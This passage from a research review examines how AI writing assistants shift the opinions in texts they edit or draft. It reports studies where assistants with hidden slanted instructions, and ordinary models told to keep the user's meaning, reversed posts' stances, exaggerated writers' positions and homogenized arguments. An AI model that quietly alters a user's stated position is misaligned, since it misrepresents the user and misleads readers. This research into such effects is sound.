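A single experiment could test most of these explanations. One group would write without help and another with a slanted assistant, as in the earlier studies. Three more groups would use altered versions of the slanted setup. In the first, people would expect to write and would see the suggestions while planning, but the session would end before they typed anything. In the second, the assistant would use only arguments the participant had listed in a survey weeks earlier. In the third, the suggestions would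 still favor one side but would stay on topics the writer had already raised. The table shows whether each explanation, on its own, predicts a shift in attitude.

| Explanation | Nothing written | Only familiar arguments | Only the writer's own topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-perception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biased scanning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information | Yes | No | Yes |
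| Agenda-setting | Yes | Yes | No |

Dissonance and self-perception predict the same pattern. To tell them apart, the researchers could randomly vary how much the suggestions differ from the opinion each participant gave in the survey. Fazio and colleagues' work suggests that self-perception should explain shifts after people write something close to their earlier view, and dissonance should explain shifts after they write something that contradicts it.

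Several mechanisms probably work together, so the researchers would need to compare the sizes of the shifts, which takes many participants. Each group would need almost 1,600 people, or nearly 8,000 in total, to give an 80% chance of detecting that an altered version halves a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size found in 2023. A second survey a month later would show which shifts last.

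### Why the answer matters over years of use

If assistants change minds by providing information, the effect should fade as people become familiar with the arguments, and people who already follow a debate closely should hardly be affected. Hearing the other side's arguments elsewhere should also offset the effect.

Effects that depend on writing would not run out in this way, because each assisted letter or post gives its writer another text to be consistent with or to infer their own views from. People may also hold a view for longer if they have argued for it themselves. Greenwald cites two studies from the 1960s in which persuasion lasted longer when people had argued for a position than when they had only read or heard the arguments.

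Writers could build up habits of attention even if each shift in opinion fades. Someone who reads a suggestion at every pause gets less practice at deciding what to say next, and may come to rely on the assistant for it. The two participants who stopped reading whole suggestions did so while writing one short essay. Nobody knows whether months of use would strengthen this habit, or whether people would learn to ignore the suggestions as they ignore advertisements.

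The remedy also depends on the mechanism. If attention is the problem, checking the finished text for bias comes too late, because the writer has already done the thinking. Bhat and colleagues recommend that assistants complete a sentence in place only when the writer's direction is clear. They also recommend that suggestions which could change the topic or stance appear less often and off to the side. An assistant could also wait longer before suggesting text when the writer pauses.

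## Do ordinary assistants change the opinion in a text they are asked to edit?

The assistants in the experiments on latent persuasion had hidden instructions to take a side. Most people use assistants without such instructions and ask only for a clearer or livelier text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that kind of help also changes the opinion a text expresses. In the study, nine models wrote social media posts on 13 contested topics.

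The nine models came from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Anyone can download eight of them, and the other was OpenAI's commercial GPT-5.6 Luna. One task was to improve old Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. This imitated a LinkedIn feature that the company dropped after more than two years. The other task was to turn one-sentence arguments from the web, on topics such as gun control and the death penalty, into posts. The models were always instructed to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Each model produced 15 versions of every text, five for each of three wordings of the request.

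### How to measure directional bias

Tsirtsis and colleagues gave each text a stance score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). They used embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of texts that people had labeled as in favor, and did the same for texts labeled as against. A new text scores higher the closer its embedding is to the "in favor" average and the further it is from the "against" average. They combined the results from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

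The directional bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. A single edit is weak evidence of whether an assistant favors one side, because an assistant that makes everyone sound surer will raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores. Suppose a supporter's post rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and an opponent's falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The changes cancel out, so the average directional bias is zero, although the posts are now further apart. If the opponent's post instead rises to 0.4, the average change is 0.15 in favor. The researchers therefore sampled up to 200 posts from each side of a topic.

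Because 15 edits of the same post are not independent evidence, the researchers estimated the average change with a mixed-effects model, which allows each post and each wording of the request to have its own typical change. In the main analysis, they left out edits that reversed the original post's position, since a writer would be unlikely to publish them.

### Which way the edits moved

When asked to improve the Twitter posts, Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, moved them towards "in favor" on five of the six topics and towards "against" on atheism. All six shifts were statistically distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for the other models and for the web arguments, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias.

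When an edit reversed the opinion in a text, it usually moved the text in the same direction as the other edits did. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna. The last two rows come from the web arguments and the others from the Twitter posts.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | Luna: against to in favor | Luna: in favor to against |
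|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Luna changed the side a text took much less often than Gemma did on most topics, but its changes on feminism, gun control and the death penalty still went mostly in the same direction as Gemma's. The climate change figures are less reliable because the Twitter collection has only 26 "against" posts on that topic, according to *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025).

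Some of these reversals are obvious. Ministral turned a sarcastic post about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into a warning that ended with #ClimateAction. Llama 3.1 8B added #ProChoice when it rewrote a post that called abortion murder. Most writers would catch edits like these, but they are less likely to notice a small shift towards one side. Participants in the British experiment left the AI's paragraph unchanged 77% of the time.

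The biases were largely similar across model families, perhaps because developers train their models on much of the same internet text. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) had also found similar biases across eight models from late 2024, which they asked to write about 212 political issues from scratch. The requests came from real users' prompts and did not specify a side. Each model still took one stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues, and these stances hardly differed between models. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, where Qwen, a Chinese model, was less critical than the others. People who switch from one company's assistant to another may therefore get much the same bias.

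### Why a model's stated opinion is a poor guide

In a test by Tsirtsis and colleagues, a model's stated opinion only partly predicted the bias of its edits. They asked models to write a statement about each topic and scored these statements like the other texts. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias of its edits was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stated opinion therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in bias. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only six topics and five models, and the models resemble one another.

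The models wrote favorably about atheism when asked, but their edits tended to make other people's posts less favorable to it. Someone who had tested only what the models said about atheism would have expected the edits to shift posts in its favor.

Tone may explain this, although Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test the idea. When Gemma 3 12B rewrote a post claiming that Jesus was never real, the new version described how his story continues to inspire people, and the score fell from 0.76 to 0.11. A model that tries to make a post more engaging may make it more uplifting, and uplifting posts about atheism are often religious. According to *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), 60% of the collection's posts on atheism have a positive tone, while 63% oppose atheism. In the collection as a whole, posts against something mostly sound negative, so on other topics a more cheerful version would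 look more like a post in favor. This could also explain why Gemma's edits favored both Clinton and Trump, which would be hard to explain by partisan bias.

The models' political leanings probably also play a part. The models moved arguments about the death penalty toward opposing it, and those Röttger and colleagues tested in 2024 also mostly opposed it when nobody had asked them to take a side. The atheism exception may not apply to every model, since Luna turned slightly more posts in favor of atheism than against it.

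### Can a classifier tell stance from style?

The combined classifier matched human labels on 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the web arguments. Among the Twitter topics, it was least accurate on feminism, at 81.6%, which is also the topic where Gemma's edits most often switched a post's side. Random classifier errors are unlikely to explain those switches, because they would go in both directions, and almost all of the switches went in one.

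A systematic mistake would be harder to detect. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the classifier's accuracy only on texts written by people. If it labels polished, cheerful wording as support, its results will show a bias even in edits that keep the writer's position. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) labeled the Twitter posts for both stance and tone, and they point out in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* that people can express the same stance in a positive or a negative tone.

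Embeddings are prone to confusing similar wording with similar opinions. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, had a model write two variations on each of 875 opinions, one that kept the stance but changed the wording and one that reversed the stance but kept most of the wording. Four widely used embedding models placed the text with the same stance closer to the original only 6% to 48% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did better on ordinary texts, at 58% to 65%, apparently because people who agree also tend to use similar words.

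Tsirtsis and colleagues used other embedding models, instructed them to look for stance and compared each text with labeled examples, so their classifier is probably better at telling stance apart from wording. But its high accuracy on human posts doesn't prove that, because stance and wording usually go together in those posts, while an edit can change the wording and keep the stance.

The score also measures how confident the classifier is about which side a text takes, not how strongly the writer feels. In one post, the writer was scared they might become a vicar, which people kept asking about. The post scored 0.23 on atheism. After Gemma 3 27B added a request for prayers, the score fell to 0.06. The edited post sounds more religious, but its writer hardly seems more opposed to atheism.

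Another check supports the scores. The researchers told Gemma 3 12B to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the bias in its edits moved in the expected directions. On abortion, the bias reversed under the more conservative instructions. The classifier can therefore detect real changes in stance. But if the classifier mistook a cheerful tone for support, it would do so whatever views the model was told to hold, so this check would not reveal the mistake.

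People from both sides of each topic could settle the question by rating original and edited posts without knowing which were which. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving human participants in future work. Until someone runs such a test, the direction of the bias is better supported than its size, and any error in the size carries over into their network model, which is built on these scores.

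### How models and writers revise the same essay

An assistant's edits are easier to interpret when compared with the edits the writer would have made. Abdulhai and colleagues made this comparison using essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The students revised their own drafts after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

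The students' revisions changed the essays' embeddings slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns and made the essays more formal. They also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edits moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they base this on examples rather than a count of the essays whose position changed. In one example, a student wrote that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude, which was supposed to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer, and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason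 for it.

The study also reports large changes after requests for "minimal" edits, but the prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which invites far more than light corrections. The grammar request is a fairer test of a small edit. When the models saw only the draft, the average change in one set of embeddings was between 0.010 and 0.013. When GPT-5 mini and Gemini also saw the expert's comments, the change was about three times as large, at 0.042 and 0.033. Many of these comments concerned claims and evidence, which gave the models a reason to change the content. Models seem to alter a text much less when asked only to correct its grammar, though a single changed sentence can still matter.

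Newer models also change writing style in similar ways. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, March 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three shifted the style in the same direction on 13 measures, for example by using fewer contractions and longer words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not alter their direction.

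Van Nuenen concluded that the models changed the form of the stories but not their content, because the embeddings of the originals and rewrites had a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model in part of their analysis but interpreted the shifts they found as changes in meaning. The results from Blair and colleagues suggest that embeddings alone cannot support either conclusion. A large shift in embeddings may be mostly a change of style, and two texts with very similar embeddings can take opposite sides.

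### When the model writes most of the essay

Many people ask for more than an edit. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without AI and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini. Of those with access, 28 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. A second model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI.

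GPT-4o mini may write neutral texts when nobody gives it a position. In the tests by Röttger and colleagues, it was mostly neutral on 69 of the 212 issues. Even when told which side to take, it often mentioned points for the other side. The heavy users in the trial rated their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them, so they may have seen little reason to correct the essays.

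The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but not how much people used it, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused the neutrality. A fair test would compare everyone who had access, including the twelve who refused to let the model write any of their essay, with everyone who had no access.

Comparing everyone who had access to AI with the group without it would require many more people. Suppose 40% of the essays in the group without AI were neutral, which would put the share among heavy users at about 68%. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the group without AI, the share among all 55 people with access would be about 54%. That is 14 points higher than without AI, but the margin of error for groups this small is about 19 points either way. Researchers could also ask everyone for their opinion beforehand and assign some people to have the model draft the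 whole essay. The 2021 essays avoid the problem of self-selection because the models edited every student's draft.

### Peer reviews

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers have professional reasons to be careful. The detector Pangram had flagged 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by an AI.

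The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the human reviews gave 4.13. The difference is 0.3 points, although the study's abstract describes it as a full point. The AI reviews named poor clarity as a weakness 58% less often than the human reviews did, and praised reproducibility more than twice as often.

Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences in the papers' quality can't explain these results, but differences between the reviewers might. Someone who is short of time or unfamiliar with the subject may be more likely to use AI, and might also have given a higher score without it. There is also no human draft to compare with each AI review, so the data can't show whether the model changed a reviewer's judgment or supplied one the reviewer had never formed.

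## What do readers infer from AI-assisted opinion writing, and does it persuade them?

A letter or post affects public opinion through the people who read it, and a classifier that scores how an edit changes the text doesn't measure their reactions. The most thorough evidence on readers comes from Röttger and colleagues, who ran five studies in Britain between June 2025 and June 2026 with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers.

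### The same people with and without AI

In the main study, each of the 1,501 writers covered three political propositions chosen at random from 100, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. The AI paragraphs came from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. Every writer also wrote a paragraph alone, so the researchers could compare the same person with and without AI. This avoids the self-selection in the trial on money and happiness.

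After writing their own paragraph and editing one from an AI, writers chose which they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They had left most of the AI paragraphs untouched, and in 63% of cases they strictly preferred the AI's version to their own. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. They weren't choosing the AI's version to save effort, since both paragraphs were already written.

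Another 10,017 people, who did not know AI was involved, each rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its writer. For the main analysis, the researchers dropped the roughly one in six cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because people would rarely send an AI text they liked less than their own.

Readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs differently than unassisted ones on all 29 attributes. They found the assisted paragraphs 9.0 points clearer and 22.7 points more informative on scales from 0 to 100. They judged the writers more extreme, more confident, more optimistic and less angry, and the odds that readers judged them more educated were 5.3 times as high. All three models changed the ratings in much the same way.

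The assisted writers also seemed more alike, with ratings varying less on 22 of the 29 attributes. They can seem both more alike and more extreme if supporters and opponents move away from the middle in opposite directions while all coming to sound equally sure and well informed. Extremity here means distance from the middle on either side, so the result does not imply a bias toward one side.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' ratings of themselves, and found that the impressions were less accurate when readers saw the AI-assisted version. This suggests that the assistant did not simply help people express strong views they had struggled to put into words. Writers may therefore feel that an assistant has captured their opinion when it has made that opinion harder for others to judge.

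### Why warnings and instructions did not help

Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of this effect at 35.0 on average, compared with 80.8 for making their writing clearer. Yet they mostly accepted text that had both effects. They may not have known about the added extremity, or may have tolerated it for the sake of clarity.

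The second study, whose notices made no reliable difference, tested the first possibility. One version of the notice named effects that writers welcome, another named effects they dislike, and a third named both. Each version went to only 154 to 185 people, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. But a writer can know that AI often exaggerates and still fail to notice the exaggeration in a particular paragraph. Writers know what they meant, so they may read a firm sentence as the milder claim they had in mind, while readers have only the sentence to go on. This would explain why a general warning failed, though the study did not test it.

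In the third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the researchers tried to change the assistant's text instead. The models wrote from bullet points, the method that had added the most extremity in the main study. Without intervention, the assisted paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers then added 113 words to the prompt that explained the problem and told the model not to distort the writer's stance. The increase was still 6.2 points, and the drop from 7.4 could be due to chance.

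One possible reason is that the model lacked the information it needed to follow the instruction. Bullet points list reasons for a position but often leave out qualifiers, such as "perhaps" or "in most cases", that the writer would add in a full paragraph. A model given only the bullet points has to infer how strongly the writer would have stated each reason.

### Choosing among several drafts

The other intervention estimated the missing information. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from the main study to train two scoring models. One uses a writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written alone, on a scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favor). The other predicts where readers would place an AI draft. The assistant wrote two sets of five drafts, and the system chose the draft whose predicted score was closest to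 the one predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

The system scores each draft by how much its extremity differs from that of the writer's own paragraph. Extremity is the distance between a text's predicted position and 50, so the difference is |*d* − 50| − |*t* − 50|, where *d* is the draft's predicted position and *t* is the paragraph's. The system multiplies the size of this difference by 0.688 if the draft is more extreme than the paragraph and by 0.448 if it is milder, then picks the draft with the lowest score. These weights are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of distortion.

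Suppose readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, and the assistant has produced drafts at 85 and 52. The draft at 85 is 15 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 10.3. The draft at 52 is 18 points too mild but gets a penalty of only 8.1, so the system chooses it even though it is further from the writer's position. The formula also ignores which side a draft takes. A draft at 30 would get no penalty because it is as extreme as one at 70, although a model working from the writer's own reasons should rarely produce one.

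This method reduced the added extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points, a cut of 54.6%. But writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. The chosen drafts also raised perceived confidence and perceived clarity by about 27% less each than ordinary AI paragraphs did.

These losses occur because readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find them more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). A system that picks milder drafts will therefore often pick ones that sound less sure and less clear. Developers who compete for users have little reason to accept these losses. But writers still preferred the milder AI text to their own almost half the time, so a less distorting assistant could probably find users.

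### Do assisted texts win more trust and change more minds?

The last two studies used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Each pair had a writer's own paragraph and the AI-assisted one based on their bullet points. Half were the pairs whose two paragraphs differed most in their ratings on the 20 scales from 0 to 100, and half were the pairs that differed least.

In the trust study, 802 readers played four rounds of a game with real money. In each round they read a paragraph, received 20 pence and decided how much to pass to its author. The researchers told them that the author would get three times that amount and could send some of it back, so passing more meant trusting the author more. Readers passed 1.56 pence more on average when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The gap was 0.58 pence for the pairs with the smallest differences in ratings and 2.49 pence for those with the largest.

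In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's side, on a 100-point scale, than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.87 points for the pairs of paragraphs with the largest differences in ratings, and there was no detectable advantage for those with the smallest.

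The design cannot show that added extremity makes a text more persuasive. The measure used to sort the pairs averages changes in all 20 ratings, including informativeness, which rose much more than extremity did. The researchers also did not decide at random which paragraphs the AI would change most. A pair could show a large difference because the writer's own paragraph was vague or thin, and a competent replacement should be more persuasive even if it were no more extreme. Researchers could separate these causes by making some paragraphs more informative but no firmer, and others firmer but no more informative.

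The effect on public opinion depends on who uses AI assistants, because assistance makes a paragraph more persuasive for whichever side it takes. If supporters and opponents of a policy use assistants equally, the extra persuasion should roughly cancel out. If only supporters use them, someone who reads one paragraph from each side might end up about 1.4 points closer to the supporters than if nobody had used AI. This estimate assumes that the effects of the two paragraphs add up. The study measured opinions right after reading, so it does not show whether the advantage lasts.

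Readers might react differently if they knew AI had helped write a text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) examined this with 261 participants and six kinds of writing. After disclosure, participants' impressions of an author depended on how much of the text AI had written, how much effort they thought the author had made, and the emotional context. Earlier work cited in the paper found that disclosure can reduce trust, so the extra trust in the money game might shrink or disappear if the paragraphs were labeled. But writers rarely disclose AI help in newspapers or parliaments, so the blind ratings are probably closer to how people read such texts now.

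### More extreme or more neutral?

Other studies seem to contradict the finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. Heavy AI users in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues produced more neutral essays than people without AI. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.4% of AI essays on questions with two clear sides took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of human ones. *CLEAR* (2025), which evaluated how language models rewrite arguments, found that Llama 3.1 tended to make the tone more neutral.

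The studies gave the models different tasks and measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What the model received | Who chose the position | Who or what judged the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | A rating, bullet points or a full paragraph | The writer | Human readers | More extreme |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essay trial | Whatever the writer asked for | The writer or the model | GPT-4o | More often neutral |
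| Kim and colleagues | Only the debate question | The model | A Gemini model | Less often strong |
| *CLEAR* | A finished human text | The writer | Sentiment software | More neutral in tone |

The most likely explanation is that models argue for a position when they receive one and hedge otherwise. In an invented example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education, and the assistant strengthens this into a call to "embrace" it.

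Kim and colleagues' comparison also has an unusual human baseline. The human essays came from people the *New York Times* had invited to contribute to a debate, who are likely to have firm views. The models argued less firmly than these commentators, but they wrote without a person's draft, so the study didn't test whether an assistant weakens the stance of someone who asks for help.

*CLEAR* measured tone but not stance, and the two don't always change together. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed less angry but more extreme.

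Even when a study measures only stance, the average distance from the middle of the scale and the share of neutral texts can both rise. For example, five writers might hold opinions 10, 10, 30, 30 and 30 points from the middle. If an assistant moves the texts of the two lukewarm writers to the middle and those of the other three 10 points further out, the average distance rises from 22 to 24 points and the share of neutral texts rises from zero to 40%. A study that reported only one of these measures would miss the change in the other.

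Human and automated ratings may also depend on different features of the text. Readers link confidence with extremity, so a more assertive paragraph may strike them as more extreme even if it reaches the same conclusion. A model that sorts essays into "for", "against" and "neutral" would put both versions in the same group. When one member of Kim and colleagues' team labeled 20 essays on their five-step scale of stance, the labels matched the automated ones 70% of the time. That is good enough to compare large groups of essays but leaves room for systematic differences between people and software.

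Researchers could settle the question by recording people's opinions and then randomly assigning whether an assistant sees only the question, the writer's position or a full draft. Human readers and automated judges would rate every text. For now, Röttger and colleagues' result is the best guide to what happens when people with a view ask for help expressing it, and the essay trial is a weaker guide to what happens when people let the model find an answer. If both patterns hold outside these studies, assistants could make committed people sound firmer and produce many noncommittal texts for people who had not made up their minds.

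### How misread neighbors could change perceived opinion

Readers use other people's posts and letters to judge what the public thinks, as well as what each writer thinks. They are not very good at this even without AI. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed research covering 434 measured perceptions of other people's views, behavior and characteristics. More than half of respondents came within half a standard deviation of the truth for only a fifth of the main perceptions analyzed. The errors usually leaned in one direction and were larger when people judged a group they did not belong to.

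People can be wrong about which opinions are popular. According to *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Americans underestimate support for popular climate policies by nearly half. *Illusory interparty disagreement* similarly found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which hate speech to censor first but believed they disagreed.

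These errors can arise when people generalize from the opinions they see. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* presents a model in which each person counts how many of their eight neighbors in a network express a given view and uses the result as an estimate for the whole population. Under some conditions, people who hold the majority opinion come to believe they are in the minority, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. People in the model count expressed views rather than private beliefs, so anything that changes what their neighbors appear to say can change the estimate.

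A writing assistant could change how public opinion looks before anyone changes their mind. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, half of a town's residents rate their support for a proposal at 40 and half at 60, a gap of 20 points. If an assistant makes everyone seem 5 points more extreme, readers will see opinions of 35 and 65, a gap of 30 points. If only a quarter of the texts are assisted, the average gap will be 22.5 points. If every supporter uses an assistant for every text and no opponent uses one, the town's average will seem to be 52.5 instead of 50.

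Homogenization could make the two sides seem even further apart. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* proposes that people judge differences of opinion against the variety within their own group, so the same distance from the other side feels larger when that variety shrinks. The paper's model, applied to German survey data on climate change, implies that people may experience a different level of polarization from the one an outside observer would measure. However, this is a prediction about perception, and it did not involve AI-assisted texts.

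Readers might then change what they say. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* cites a large body of research in which people follow what they think the majority does or approves of, even when they have misjudged it. Someone who thinks few others share their view may keep quiet, which makes the view look even rarer, a process known as the spiral of silence. If AI-assisted posts made one side seem larger, some people on the other side might stop posting without changing their minds.

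Studies that correct people's mistaken ideas about what others believe suggest that these corrections may have little effect on what people say and do. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believe that humans contribute to climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. When the researchers told some of those who held this belief how common it was, they became more willing to express their opinion by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which could be due to chance. Their willingness to change their lifestyle and their support for government action hardly changed. Bursztyn and Yang also found that corrections usually improve people's estimates, but that large changes in behavior mostly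 appear only in studies that measure it immediately.

A single statistic may not affect readers the way a feed full of opinions does, though. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, qualitative and narrative information tended to correct misperceptions more than other kinds did, and posts and letters are closer to narrative than to statistics. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested the effect of visible opinions directly. They showed 3,868 Americans three social media posts supporting racial justice, with no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments from real Facebook users under each. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the posts' position by 0.12 standard deviations and cut the share of people willing to donate to the organization by 5.3 percentage points, from 73%. Supportive comments had no clear effect.

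Misjudging the public can explain only part of this result. After reading opposing comments, Democrats thought progressive views were less common among the other participants, but Republicans' estimates did not change reliably and independents' did not change at all. Yet donations fell among both Democrats and Republicans, so the comments may also have persuaded people directly or made the organization seem less legitimate.

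Nobody appears to have tested whether AI-assisted texts change what readers think the public believes. Röttger and colleagues asked readers about individual writers, and people may discount forceful posts when they judge the population as a whole. The paired paragraphs from that study would make a direct test fairly easy. One group of readers would see a feed of the writers' own paragraphs, and another would see the same writers' AI-assisted versions. Both groups would estimate how many of the writers support each proposition and how strongly, and researchers could compare these estimates with the ratings the writers gave before any AI was involved.

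## Do people who share an assistant end up making the same arguments?

People who read posts and letters learn what the public thinks and why. If assistants keep suggesting the same few reasons, readers may never see the others. Researchers have looked for this homogenization in co-writing experiments, in real application essays and in essays that models wrote on their own.

### The first experiments

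Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 freelance writers to write essays on questions such as which things students learn at school are most important. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. With either model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but didn't have to use any of the suggestions. The study collected 100 essays for each way of writing.

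GPT-3 and InstructGPT each supplied about a third of the text, but only InstructGPT made the essays clearly more alike. The researchers had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then grouped points with similar wording. At one similarity threshold, the number of distinct points was 94.1% of the total when people wrote alone, 92.7% with GPT-3 and 87.7% with InstructGPT. A looser threshold roughly halved all three figures but kept their order. Training on human feedback, which makes models better at following instructions, may therefore also narrow what they suggest.

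The narrowing came from the text InstructGPT contributed. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone, which Padmakumar and He consider fairly good news. Less reassuringly, Bhat and colleagues found in their reanalysis that writers typed more about topics an assistant had raised. Both results can be true, because people can write about a suggested topic in their own words.

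A model can also improve each text while making the texts more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning who had used AI. They rated stories by writers who could request up to five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories by unassisted writers, with "useful" meaning suitable for the audience and likely to be publishable. The least creative writers gained the most from access to AI ideas.

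However, stories by people with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the the full range of scores among unassisted stories when writers could request one idea, and by 8.9% when they could request five. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied what AI-assisted texts converge toward in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Just over half received short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which was not told to favor either culture. Its most common suggestions included "is pizza because",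 "is sushi because" and "is christmas because".

The suggestions made the 472 texts more alike within each country and made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. Indian participants took 53% of their text from the assistant, compared with 42% for Americans, and had to modify its suggestions in more of their texts. Some Indian participants described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. The groups had only 24 to 36 people each, but the result suggests that an assistant changes texts most when the writer would otherwise write very differently from the model.

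### Essays before and after ChatGPT

The experiments cannot show how much texts converge when people choose when to use AI. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements from 372,793 college applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within and across essays. Raters still judged them more creative, even when considering many essays together, apparently because the varied wording impressed them.

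Other things could have changed between the two periods, such as who applied, but using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas in the researchers' three controlled experiments. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that the shifts were particularly large among racial and linguistic minority applicants. Like the results from India, this could mean that people whose writing differs more from a model's defaults lose more of what makes it distinctive.

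Many applicants now use AI for much more than light editing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran an AI detector on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, although the program prohibited this. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT.

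Changes in vocabulary are easier to detect than changes in ideas, but they are weaker evidence that people are making the same arguments. According to *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), Mak and Walasek found that words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve", "crucial" and "intricate", became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024. Students could use all of these words and still make different arguments. In the personal statements, by contrast, more varied wording hid more similar ideas.

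### How to count unique arguments

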